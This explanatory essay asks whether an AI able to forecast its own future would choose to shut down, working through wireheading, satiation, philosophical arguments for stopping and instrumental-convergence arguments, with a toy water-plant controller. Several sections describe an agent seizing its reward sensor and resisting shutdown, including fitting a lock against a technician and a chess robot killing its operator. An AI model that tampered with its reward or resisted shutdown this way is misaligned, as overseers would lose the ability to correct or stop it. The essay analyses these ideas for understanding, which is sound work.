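# Would an AI that can forecast its own future choose to shut down?

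## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Computer scientists use the word *agent* for a program that takes in observations and chooses actions based on what it expects them to lead to. A chess engine is a narrow agent because it looks ahead only at moves on a board. A much more capable agent could predict its own future, including what it will be doing next year, how far it will have got with its task, and how well it will have done by its own standard. Philosophers, AI researchers and many forum commenters have asked whether such an agent would choose to keep running or shut itself down.

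The worry behind the question is that an agent might gain nothing by going on if it already knows how everything turns out, or if it can get the reward now by faking its own success.

### How people have asked it

One of the plainest versions appeared on 2 August 2018 on The Philosophy Forum, an online discussion board. In *Artificial Intelligence, Will, and Existence*, schopenhauer1 (2018) imagined AIs building faster AIs until they could grow no further, and guessed that the result would "eventually shut itself down as it will not see the point in maintaining itself". The idea came from Joe Rogan's podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. As schopenhauer1 remembered it, they discussed robots that reach a certain level of growth, get bored and switch themselves off. The post also drew on Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that human beings strive after one goal only to find another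 behind it. In schopenhauer1's view, an intelligence without that striving would have no motive to continue.

Other members objected within hours. Marchesk thought an AI might not care whether anything is meaningful and would just keep computing. Akanthinos pointed out that programmers can code goals and motivation into a machine, and that something which merely holds all information is closer to a library than to an intelligence. Relativist added that deliberation needs a goal. These replies identify a weakness in schopenhauer1's argument. The machine it describes has no goals, so it is unclear why it would do anything, including work out that it ought to stop. A more interesting agent has goals, foresees how its pursuit of them will go, and only then loses its reason to pursue them.

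Other questions start from *reward*, a number that many AI systems receive as a measure of how well they are doing. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the thread *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2* discussed a popular January 2015 article about the dangers of superintelligence. One commenter liked mint chocolate ice cream but said they would not fill the world with it if they could rewire themselves: "I would optimize myself to maximize my reward". The commenter asked why a superintelligent machine would be any different.

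Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, put this idea in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that he called the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. He wrote that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The tweet was in circulation by April 2018, when Handelman (2018) reposted it in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*. Jason Kottke added foresight to the idea in a blog post, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. He imagined the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical AI, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips, foreseeing the enormous labour ahead and opting out. He also found a precursor in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a clever machine first considers whether it would be easier to do a task or to get out of it.

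### Four outcomes

These conversations mix several different outcomes. Bach wrote about an AI that hacks its reward. Kottke's paperclip maker medicates itself until it no longer cares about paperclips, which is a change of goal. The LessWrong question *Artificial intelligence wireheading* supposes that an AI would raise its own reward number in a loop and so "brick" itself, becoming unresponsive and uninterested in anything else. An observer might well think this AI had switched itself off, though its processor would still be busy.

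*Shutdown* means a permanent end to the agent's observations and actions, whether chosen or imposed, after which no agent remains to be satisfied or bored.

*Wireheading* means raising the measured reward by controlling the measurement instead of doing what it was meant to measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses the word in this sense for present-day systems. The term goes back to experiments on rats. Researchers implanted electrodes that let the animals stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button, and some rats pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst, according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles. A wireheading agent is still running, and it needs to be if it cares about its total reward over time, because the total grows only while something is there to receive the reward. The danger therefore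 depends on what else the agent does. AISafety.info points out that wireheading could be harmless if the AI then did nothing else, but a serious problem if a powerful AI took steps to prevent people from interrupting it.

*Satiation* is a state in which more of what the agent wants adds nothing to its utility, the number by which it ranks outcomes. It involves no tampering. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem*, a LessWrong post that lays out the argument from Bach's line at length, imagined a paperclip maker that stops making paperclips because it concludes that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many. The fact that another paperclip would add nothing gives it no reason to shut itself down as well.

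The remaining outcome is the dull one, in which the agent carries on with its task, forecast and all.

Reward hacking can also lead to shutdown. A different commenter under *The Lebowski Theorem* expected people to turn off an AI within days if it openly hacked its reward. That AI would be shut down without having preferred it, so an observer can infer little about what an AI was trying to do from the fact that it is off.

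### Nothing worth doing, and stopping as the better choice

Later in the 2018 thread, schopenhauer1 suggested that a perfect robot might realise that "being and not being were equivalent" for it. If that is literally true, the robot has no reason to prefer either, and so no reason to switch itself off. Switching off is an action, and an agent that needs a reason to act would need a reason to do that too.

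Suppose an agent scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. "Nothing is worth doing" then means that all the scores are equal, so the agent's behaviour depends on the tie-breaking rule its designers gave it, such as picking at random, taking the first item on the list, or leaving things as they are. Marchesk's AI, which goes on computing without caring, and an AI that quits fit this description equally well. "Stopping is better than continuing" is a stronger claim, because it means that stopping scores higher than every way of continuing.

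A person who finds nothing worth doing usually also has something to escape, because boredom and futility are unpleasant. A machine has something to escape only if its design or training assigns a negative value to having nothing worth doing.

Stopping can also be strictly better than continuing for other reasons. The agent's operation might damage what it cares about, as when a cleaning machine leaks oil into the water. Or the agent might value stopping for its own sake, rather than because it has concluded that everything is pointless. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes building agents whose final goal is to be shut down. Their environment would prevent them from reaching that goal, ideally until they develop a dangerous capability. Until then they could do useful work, and if the capability appeared, they would use it to destroy themselves instead of harming people.

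### A controller with ten days left

The remaining terms are easier to follow with a case in hand. An AI controls a small water-treatment plant and has ten days left to run. Each morning it has three options:

- *Work*: it tries to clean one tank, and succeeds with probability 0.6. A sensor pays it 1 for each tank it cleans.
- *Seize*: it alters the sensor so that the sensor pays 1 every day from today, whatever the state of the tanks. It cleans nothing.
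- *Stop*: it switches itself off permanently.

The controller's reward is the number the sensor sends it at each step. Engineers can use reward to train a program, adjusting it so that actions that brought high reward become more likely. The finished program need not aim at the number or even keep receiving it. In other designs, the agent itself works out which actions will bring the most reward and takes them. The argument for wireheading applies only to this kind of agent, or to a trained system that has come to behave like one.

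A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It implies nothing about feelings. To say that the controller "wants" clean tanks is to say only that its rule gives higher numbers to outcomes with more of them. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent compares them by *expected utility*, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

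EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is one of its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and u(o) is its utility. If utility is the number of tanks cleaned, one day of work has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

To look further ahead, an agent needs a *value function*, its estimate of the total future reward or utility that follows from a situation or action. Write V(n) for the value of having n days left and working on all of them. Today's work is worth 0.6 on average, and tomorrow brings the same problem with one day fewer, so V(n) = 0.6 + V(n − 1), with V(0) = 0. That gives V(10) = 6 on the first morning and V(6) = 3.6 after four days. This value is the closest thing in an ordinary agent to the "foreseen satisfaction" in the forum versions of the question, but it is an estimate of future reward, and on the first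 morning the controller has a value of 6 without having received any reward.

Many designs also apply *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies a reward t days from now by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten days away counts as about 0.35 today. Designers use discounting partly because an endless stream of rewards could otherwise add up to infinity. The controller has only ten days and does not discount, so a tank on the last day counts as much as a tank on the first.

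### Reward and the world

Ten days of work bring an expected total of 10 × 0.6 = 6 from the sensor, while seizing it at once brings 10 for certain. Honest work would match that only if every attempt succeeded, and the chance of that is 0.6 to the tenth power, about six in a thousand. Each day the controller works before seizing the sensor lowers its expected total by 0.4. Africa and Ting set out general conditions under which controlling the reward channel strictly beats doing the task in decision problems where the agent sees only part of the state of its world, and the plant is a very simple case of this.

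If the controller's utility function counted cleaned tanks instead of sensor rewards, the plant, the probabilities and the forecasts would all stay the same.

| Choice on the first morning | Expected sensor reward | Expected tanks cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Work every day | 6 | 6 |
| Seize | 10 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

For the option of working, the two columns agree, which is why people so easily treat reward and goal as one thing. They diverge once the agent can reach the sensor. A reply in the 2015 thread *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2* explains that a reward signal is a value that accompanies certain states of the world, but the matter that stores the value is also part of the world. An agent that maximises the signal can therefore raise it by bringing about those states or by altering the matter. Altering a stored number doesn't help an agent that maximises paperclips, because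 it makes no paperclips.

The commenter who had asked the original question was not persuaded. They argued that any system that pursues a goal must contain some check that returns "success" or "failure", and that the system's real goal is to get "success" from that check. This objection confuses the score the tank-counting controller computes today with the result of a check it might run later. The controller scores each option using its current forecast of the tanks. Its forecast for seizing includes a sensor that outputs 1 every day but no newly cleaned tanks, so a rule that counts tanks gives that future a 0. Adding a future self-check that reads "success" to the forecast would not change the score, because the rule counts only tanks.

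The remaining part of the objection is that engineers might try to build a controller whose goal concerns the tanks and end up with one whose goal concerns the sensor readings. The sensor column would then be the right one for that controller. No definition can rule this out, and whether it happens depends on how people build and train the system.

Both controllers can have the same forecast, correct in every detail, yet the one that values sensor reward will seize the sensor and the one that values clean tanks will clean a tank. Neither will stop, because stopping earns the least sensor reward and leaves the tanks as dirty as seizing the sensor does. Anyone arguing that *Stop* is the best choice would have to identify something of value that neither column includes, or show that being off is worth more than 0.

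## The case that foresight would lead an agent to stop

Some of the best arguments for stopping come from philosophers writing about human lives, and another comes from a dispute about how brains work. Under each argument, an agent like the water-plant controller might rank *Stop* above its other options, either because those options have no value or because the absence of wants, failures or surprises counts as an advantage.

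### If nothing matters

In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why people so often suspect that life is absurd, and argued that most of the reasons they give are bad. One reason is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that if so, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then. Another reason is that life is short, but he thought an absurd life would hardly become less absurd by lasting forever. A third is that every purpose only serves some further purpose, but he noted that someone who takes an aspirin for a headache needs no further purpose to justify it.

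Nagel's own explanation was that human beings take their projects seriously and can also step back and look at them from outside. From there, every standard they rely on seems open to doubt, and they have no higher standard to settle the matter. A mouse can't step back, so its life isn't absurd. An agent that models itself and its future presumably could, which gives the forum argument about pointless machines a respectable form:

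1. The agent can look at its goal from outside, as one possible goal among many.
2. From there it finds nothing that makes this goal more worth pursuing than another goal, or than none.
3. It therefore comes to regard every outcome as equally good.
4. It therefore prefers to stop.

Nagel would have resisted the last step. He concluded that if nothing matters, then that doesn't matter either, and he recommended irony over heroism or despair. *Is Life Absurd?* (1990) disputes both his belief that life is absurd and the comfort he offers, but Nagel's reply depends on neither, and it has an exact counterpart in expected utility calculations.

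Suppose the agent really does regard every outcome as equally good. Its utility function is then a constant: u(o) = c for every outcome o. For any action a,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × c = c × Σ P(o | a) = c

because the probabilities of an action's possible outcomes add up to 1. Every action has the expected utility c, so every action is optimal. *Work*, *Seize* and *Stop* tie. Making c a large negative number changes nothing, because an agent that assigns −1,000 to every outcome assigns −1,000 to being off as well.

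The result also doesn't depend on the probabilities. Foresight only improves an agent's estimate of P(o | a), so no forecast can break the tie, however accurate it is. This holds even if the agent foresees a million years of pointless work.

A small penalty for running would break the tie. If the controller loses 0.01 for each day of operation and nothing else affects its score, ten idle days score −0.1 and stopping at once scores 0. But this controller doesn't rank all outcomes equally, because its goal favors saving energy. An engineer who adds an energy penalty to a machine's goal might well find that the penalty makes the machine shut down once the rest of the goal has gone.

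Doubt about whether anything matters is even less of a reason to stop. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that all outcomes have the same value, c, and 1% confident that clean tanks matter. Working then scores 0.99c + 0.01 × 6, and stopping scores 0.99c + 0.01 × 0. The 0.99c terms cancel, so working scores 0.06 higher. The agent's choice therefore depends on its goal as long as it gives that goal any chance of mattering.

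I would put the weakest point of the argument earlier still, at premise 3.

An agent can find no outside support for a goal and still have that goal. The controller's rule still assigns 6 to working and 0 to stopping after the controller recognizes that its engineers could have installed a different rule. A thought like that can weaken people's motivation, but Nagel observed that they mostly go back to their lives after viewing them from the outside. It would weaken a machine's motivation only if some mechanism let the thought change the machine's scores.

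### Wants that presuppose being alive

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, came closer to describing an agent that runs out of reasons to go on living. "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir and stays 42 years old for three centuries. By then she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

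Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Someone who expects to be alive next winter wants a warm bed for it, but wanting a warm bed if one is alive gives no reason to be alive. Such desires are conditional on living. A *categorical* desire doesn't depend on the assumption that one will live, and so it can settle whether to go on. A novelist who wants to finish a book has a reason to survive until it is finished. In outline, the argument for an agent would run:

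1. Only categorical desires give an agent a reason to continue.
2. In a long enough existence, the agent will fulfil or exhaust all its categorical desires.
3. An agent with good foresight knows this in advance.
4. Such an agent therefore has no reason to continue.

Williams defended something like premise 2 with a dilemma. If Elina's character stays fixed, everything that could happen to a person of that character has already happened to her. If her character keeps changing, it is unclear why she should now care about the satisfactions of the person she will become. Even in humans, whether boredom must arrive depends on the individual's psychology. The controller has no such psychology unless someone gives it one. Its utility function assigns the same value to the millionth clean tank as to the first, and its desire for clean tanks is categorical, since a tank is clean or dirty whether or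 not the controller is running.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 3, because an agent that will lose its reasons to continue later can still have them now. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that its last categorical desire will lapse in year 300. In year 5, it still has reasons to continue for another 295 years. Similarly, the controller knows that its work will end after ten days, but this doesn't make the first day's tank less valuable.

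That leaves the agent in year 301, which has only conditional desires. An example is a controller whose only desire is that, if it is running, its casing stays cool. It ranks running cool above running hot, but it doesn't rank either of them against being off. A utility function can describe it only once someone assigns a value to being off. Suppose running cool has a utility of 1 and running hot has a utility of −1. If being off has a utility of −2, the controller keeps running however hot it expects to get. At 0, it runs only when it thinks the chance of staying cool is above one half. At 1, the same as running cool, it stops unless it is certain never to overheat.

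A programmer could produce the last of these by accident, though it sounds contrived. In elementary logic, "if the machine is running, then it is cool" is true whenever the machine is not running. A machine that maximises the probability that this sentence is true can therefore make it certain by switching itself off. Running always leaves some risk of overheating, so this agent, which has foresight and a goal, strictly prefers shutdown for a reason unrelated to boredom. This also isn't what Williams meant, because a person who wants a warm bed if alive doesn't think of dying as a way of getting one.

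Elina dies by not doing something, because staying alive requires another dose. This matters for machines because if an agent doesn't rank running against being off, and acts only when it has a reason to, whether it keeps running depends on what happens when it does nothing. Such a controller would let its power contract lapse if it had to renew it every night, but would never press its off switch if it had a permanent power supply.

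### Desires as debts

A stronger argument for stopping starts from the value of getting what one wants. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argued that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, though most people assume it is better. He called this doctrine *antifrustrationism*. The moral philosopher Peter Singer proposed a similar *debit view*, in which creating a desire opens a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt.

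An example from Kazez (2011) makes the debit view attractive. Suppose someone deviously gives you a burning desire for marshmallows and then feeds you plenty of them. It seems odd to say that you benefited overall. On the debit view, giving you the desire was bad, and the marshmallows only made up for it.

The rival view, on which every satisfied desire adds value, creates a problem for agents that can edit themselves. An agent that counted +1 for each satisfied desire could raise its score by giving itself a million desires that are already satisfied, such as a desire that seven be an odd number. The debt account removes this incentive because each of those desires would add 0.

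Applied to an agent that judges its future this way, the argument is short:

1. An unmet desire counts −1.
2. A met desire counts 0, the same as having had no desire.
3. If the agent keeps running, it will have desires, and some of them will probably go unmet.
4. If it shuts down, it will have none.
5. Shutting down therefore scores higher than running.

Unlike the argument from pointlessness, this one yields a strict preference for stopping. Suppose the controller acquires one new desire each morning, to clean that day's tank. It fails with probability 0.4, so a day's work has an expected score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, and ten days' work has an expected score of −4. Stopping scores 0. With success probability p and n days left, the expected score for working is −(1 − p) × n, which is below 0 for any p below 1. Even a controller that succeeded 999 times in 1,000 would expect −0.01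 over ten days and would stop. A controller that never failed would expect 0 and be indifferent between working and stopping.

The same arithmetic produces the best-known objection. Singer himself saw that his ledger makes it wrong, other things being equal, to have a child who will be very happy and get nearly everything they want, because a few of the child's desires will go unmet. Kazez applied the view to a set of imagined universes, including one without any sentient beings and one full of happy sheep. The universe without sentient beings ranked first because it was the only one with no unmet desires. One could revise the ledger so that a life clears its debt when, say, 90% of its desires are met. The controller with a failure rate of one in 1,000 could then keep running, but the one that fails four times in ten could not. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*,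 argues that the debit view is untenable for several reasons.

A more direct reply applies to an agent that already exists. The score of 0 for stopping assumes that an agent's desires stop counting once the agent is gone. But suppose the controller already wants all ten tanks clean on the first morning. If it then shuts down, the tanks stay dirty and ten existing desires go unmet.

| Choice on the first morning | Met +1, unmet −1, one new desire a day | Met 0, unmet −1, one new desire a day | Met 0, unmet −1, all ten desires already present |
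|---|---|---|---|
| Work every day | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In the last column, the debt account implies that the controller should work. This result depends on whether shutdown prevents desires from arising or leaves existing ones unfulfilled. People ordinarily think that death leaves desires unfulfilled, such as a novelist's wish to finish a half-written book.

David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues that coming into existence is a harm. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is there to miss it. A person who never exists therefore avoids the pains of life and loses nothing. But Benatar applies this asymmetry to starting a life, and he holds that continuing one calls for a different standard because someone who already exists has interests that death can defeat.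 A designer could therefore cite the asymmetry as a reason not to build the controller, but the controller, already running on its first morning, would need a further argument to use it as a reason to shut down.

An agent that can rewrite its own goals could also reach 0 by deleting its desires and sitting idle with its processor on. It would have no debts, so under the debt account this future scores the same as shutdown. Even an agent that accepted every premise would therefore have no reason to prefer shutdown to this idle state.

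All of this applies to an agent that counts its own met and unmet desires, whereas the original controller counts tanks. The controller would follow the debt account only if its designers had written that way of counting into its utility function. An engineer who gives an agent only penalties and no rewards comes close to doing that.

### The dark room

The last argument begins with a theory of the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that living things act to minimise *free energy*, a quantity that sets an upper limit on surprise. Surprise here measures how improbable an observation is. If an agent's model m gives an observation s the probability P(s | m), the surprise is −log P(s | m), which is 0 for an observation that was certain and higher for less probable ones.

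Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, quiet corner and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, set out the dispute as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). For a machine that can forecast its future, one can press the objection a step further:

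1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to minimise surprise.
2. A dark and unchanging room brings less surprise than anywhere else.
3. Being off brings no observations, and so no surprise at all.
4. The agent therefore goes to the dark room or, better still, switches itself off.

Friston disputes premise 2. The theory concerns average surprise relative to the agent's model, H(s | m), whereas the critics mean the variability of the input itself, H(s), which a dark room does make very low. A creature whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find a dark room surprising and leave. Friston compared this to turning up for a football match and finding the ground empty.

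Suppose an agent expects light 90% of the time and darkness 10% of the time. Observing light then produces 0.15 bits of surprise (using logarithms to base 2), and observing darkness produces 3.32. If the world matches these expectations, the agent's surprise averages 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per observation. In the dark room, it is 3.32 bits every time, even though the agent's input never varies.

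This toy agent would do even better in a room where the lamp is always on, at 0.15 bits. So the reply works only if the model predicts change, and not just a preferred kind of input. Friston accepts this and argues that models shaped by a changing world must predict movement through different sensory states.

Thornton thought the reply saved the theory by making it nearly empty. If an agent may have any model at all, minimising surprise is compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagined four camera robots in a football stadium that all minimise surprise and all see a pink blob in the corner of their image. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third expects checked textures, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and runs away.

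Friston replied that evolution or a designer would select the robot whose model best suited its environment. Clark agreed that selection narrows the choice, but pointed out that somebody still has to specify the job and the period over which surprise is averaged. Friston also conceded that dark-room agents exist, such as animals that have evolved to live in caves and whose models predict that environment.

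Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, notes that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the objection in his most recent book. Lundh answers him with a later version of the theory, in which an agent choosing a plan minimises *expected* free energy, which takes account of what the plan would reveal. A person who enters a dark room turns on the light because doing so resolves uncertainty about what is in the room. The agent's model also includes the states it prefers to be in. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about preferences by noting that the dark room is predictable, but a human being doesn't expect to spend long periods there, although a bat might.

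These replies work better for the dark room than for shutdown. An agent in a dark room still receives observations, which can be improbable under its model, but an agent that is off receives none. If the agent minimises *average* surprise per observation, its score when off is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so its designers have to choose a value. If it minimises *total* surprise, its score when off is 0, and each observation it makes while running adds 0 or more. Ten observations at 0.47 bits each would add 4.7 bits. As with the debt account, running can't improve the agent's score, so no option scores better than being off.

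Friston's theory avoids this result for living things because an organism's model assigns high probability to states in which the organism stays alive. States that lead to its death are therefore highly surprising. Natural selection explains why animals have such models. Nothing comparable guarantees that a machine will have one, because its designers could leave out any expectation of continued operation.

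Perfect foresight weakens the argument for stopping. If the agent could predict every observation that each action would bring, it would never be surprised, whether in the dark room, in a crowded street or switched off. If surprise means only failed prediction, all its options score 0, and it has no more reason to choose one than the agent for which nothing matters. Its designers would have to add something besides predictability to give it a preference.

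### Whether an argument could change the agent's goal

Even if one of these arguments were sound and a very intelligent agent understood it perfectly, the agent might still go on cleaning tanks. Whether it did would depend on the disputed relationship between intelligence and *final goals*, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If this is true, an agent can understand a proof that its goal is pointless and still have no motivation to give the goal up.

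Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged this use of the thesis in 2021. They distinguished *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has, from *general* intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking that people do, including thinking about ethics and about whether one's goals are worth having. They imagined a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go and works out that it can't win if somebody turns it off. If it can realise that, they asked, why wouldn't it also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant?

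Müller and Cannon laid out what a defender of the orthogonality thesis might say about a superintelligent agent. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the revision. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, rejected the first option because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can, and the last because an AI's goals just are what it acts towards. He left open how often it would reflect on its final goals, but his main claim was that it would rarely revise them.

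His reason is that an agent needs a criterion to compare two goals. An AI that maximises paperclips still has that goal while it considers switching to preserving ecosystems, so it will judge the switch by how many paperclips would result. Usually it will keep its goal. Häggström described an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

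The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. His answer is consistent, but it protects the theory by redescribing any counterexample. It also does little to help engineers tell which kind of machine they have built.

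*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) made a stronger case for revision by questioning whether the agent would have a sharply defined final goal. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, or if there is no paper left for it to hold and nobody left to use it. Programmers couldn't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

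Petersen argues that a machine can learn its final goals through *coherence*, by adjusting its beliefs and its partly specified goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. This is his answer to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind the reason looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Coherence avoids the dilemma, he argues, because it is substantial enough to guide the process but too formal to be a goal itself.

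On this view, reflection could lead the controller to reinterpret its goal. If its engineers told it to produce clean water and it later learned that the town had been evacuated for good, it might conclude that the goal was never about water nobody would drink. By this reasoning, it would see cleaning another tank as pointless. But stopping would be pointless too, unless the controller also cared about saving power or chemicals.

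Coherence doesn't favour stopping in other cases. Petersen cites an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. If coherence alone can't rule that out, it seems unlikely to rule out a lasting interest in clean tanks. Petersen's hope for ethical machines also depends on other beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to hold.

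Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) challenged the idea of a fixed goal on engineering grounds. It considered an AI that sets out to make people happy and plans to put them all on drugs. Loosemore argued that such a machine would know that its reasoning and design could contain errors. When its programmers told it that the plan was such an error, it would recognise the contradiction and modify itself. He also doubted that intelligent machines would have an explicit utility function. He preferred designs in which many weak constraints jointly determine the system's behaviour, as he thinks they do in human brains, rather than a single statement of the goal.

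If Loosemore is right about the design, the calculations above describe such a machine only roughly, and an argument could change its behaviour, as arguments sometimes change people's. But his claim about self-correction requires the machine both to know of an error and to give weight to what its programmers intended. He suggests including a part of the program that checks the goal against their stated intentions, which is one way to build in that weight.

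Häggström acknowledged that he might need to revise his conclusion if there are objective moral truths that an intelligent agent would discover and act on. Someone would still have to show that those truths recommend shutting down. Müller and Cannon expected a reflective superintelligence to give up paperclips for something more benign, but an agent with a benign goal would still have work to do.

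## The case that an agent with a goal would keep running

An agent with a goal has a reason to keep running so that it can pursue that goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and their utility functions from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. If he is right, the forum posters are wrong to expect a far-sighted machine to switch itself off.

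### Staying on as a means

Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the utility function gives that future a very low score, and plans that keep the robot plugged in score higher. The robot therefore has a reason to resist being unplugged, although roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug a machine. Omohundro adds that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it gains by killing him, because its utility function covers only chess and doesn't penalize murder.

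Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument more cautiously. Suppose an agent's final goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make the goal more likely if it is still around later. It therefore has a reason to be around, even if its designers gave it no concern at all for its own survival. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reasons to pursue the same few means, including survival. Applied to the choice between running and stopping, the argument is:

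1. The agent's goal concerns what happens in the future.
2. If the agent keeps running, it can do things that advance the goal.
3. If it stops, nothing else will advance the goal as well.
4. Continuing therefore scores higher than stopping.

The water-plant controller that counts clean tanks fits this pattern. Staying on is worth less with each day that passes, which limits how much work the controller would give up to avoid being shut down. It would give up one day's work to avoid losing six, but nothing on the last evening. Omohundro's chess robot is more alarming because it always has another game to win, so the value of staying on doesn't run out.

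Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", suggests something like hunger or fear. Bostrom thought this connotation was unhelpful. He pointed out that most people in modern societies have a reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions". An agent can avoid being shut down without fearing it, if it compares two forecasts and finds more clean tanks, or more won games, in the one where it keeps running.

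### What better forecasting adds

Bostrom used "intelligence" to refer roughly to skill at prediction, planning and working out which means lead to which ends. A more intelligent agent is therefore more likely to notice that survival would serve its goal, and to notice when its survival is in danger.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a technician will cut the controller's power for good at the end of day four. The controller would then lose six days of work, or 3.6 expected tanks. It could prevent this by spending the whole first day fitting a lock to the power cabinet, but it would lose 0.6 of a tank by doing so. If it knows only the one-in-ten figure, it does better without the lock, which would save an average of 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36 of a tank, less than the 0.6 lost by fitting it. The controller leaves the cabinet open and expects 6 − 0.36 = 5.64 tanks.

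Suppose the controller instead has a perfect forecast of the technician's movements. Nine times in ten, the forecast shows that nobody is coming, and the controller works all ten days for an expected 6 tanks. One time in ten, it shows that the technician is on the way, and the controller fits the lock and works the remaining nine days for an expected 5.4 tanks. The average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 5.94. The improvement of 0.3 comes entirely from resisting shutdown when the technician is coming. With the poorer forecast, the controller was easier to switch off only because it couldn't predict when it would need the lock.

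Bostrom noted that, in standard formal models, information never has negative value to an agent, since the agent can always ignore it. Those models assume that the agent doesn't care about knowledge for its own sake, and that other agents can't see into it. An agent that lost interest in its future because it could foresee it would violate the first assumption, since it would treat knowing the outcome as bad in itself. A designer could build such an agent, for instance by making it value surprise. But the controller values clean tanks, and correctly predicting that it will clean a tank doesn't make the tank any less clean.

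Foreseeing success also doesn't deliver it early. If the controller plans to stop this morning, its forecast drops from six clean tanks to none.

### Keeping the goal as well

An agent that survives but changes its goal does little for the original goal. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a malicious arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then use all its old abilities against everything it had cared about. Omohundro concluded that an agent will guard its utility function closely. Häggström's paperclip maximiser usually keeps its goal for the same reason.

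Omohundro argued that an agent able to model the effects of its actions will realise that its future versions will also want to modify themselves. It therefore has a reason to make its present goal explicit, so that those later modifications serve that goal.

Bostrom called this *goal-content integrity* and thought it was in a sense more fundamental than survival. He suggested that people tend to assume the opposite because survival is usually one of their final goals. Software can copy itself exactly or move to another machine, so keeping any one copy running may matter little as long as something continues to pursue the goal. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect continued pursuit of the goal than the survival of a particular copy.

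In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine how far the thesis holds for an agent with randomly chosen intrinsic desires. He found that instrumental rationality biases such an agent towards choices that leave less up to chance, and also towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. Many particular desires could still favour the opposite choices.

### Three ways to score a future

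Omohundro assumes that the agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has before the change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked what happens if a designer doesn't build the agent that way.

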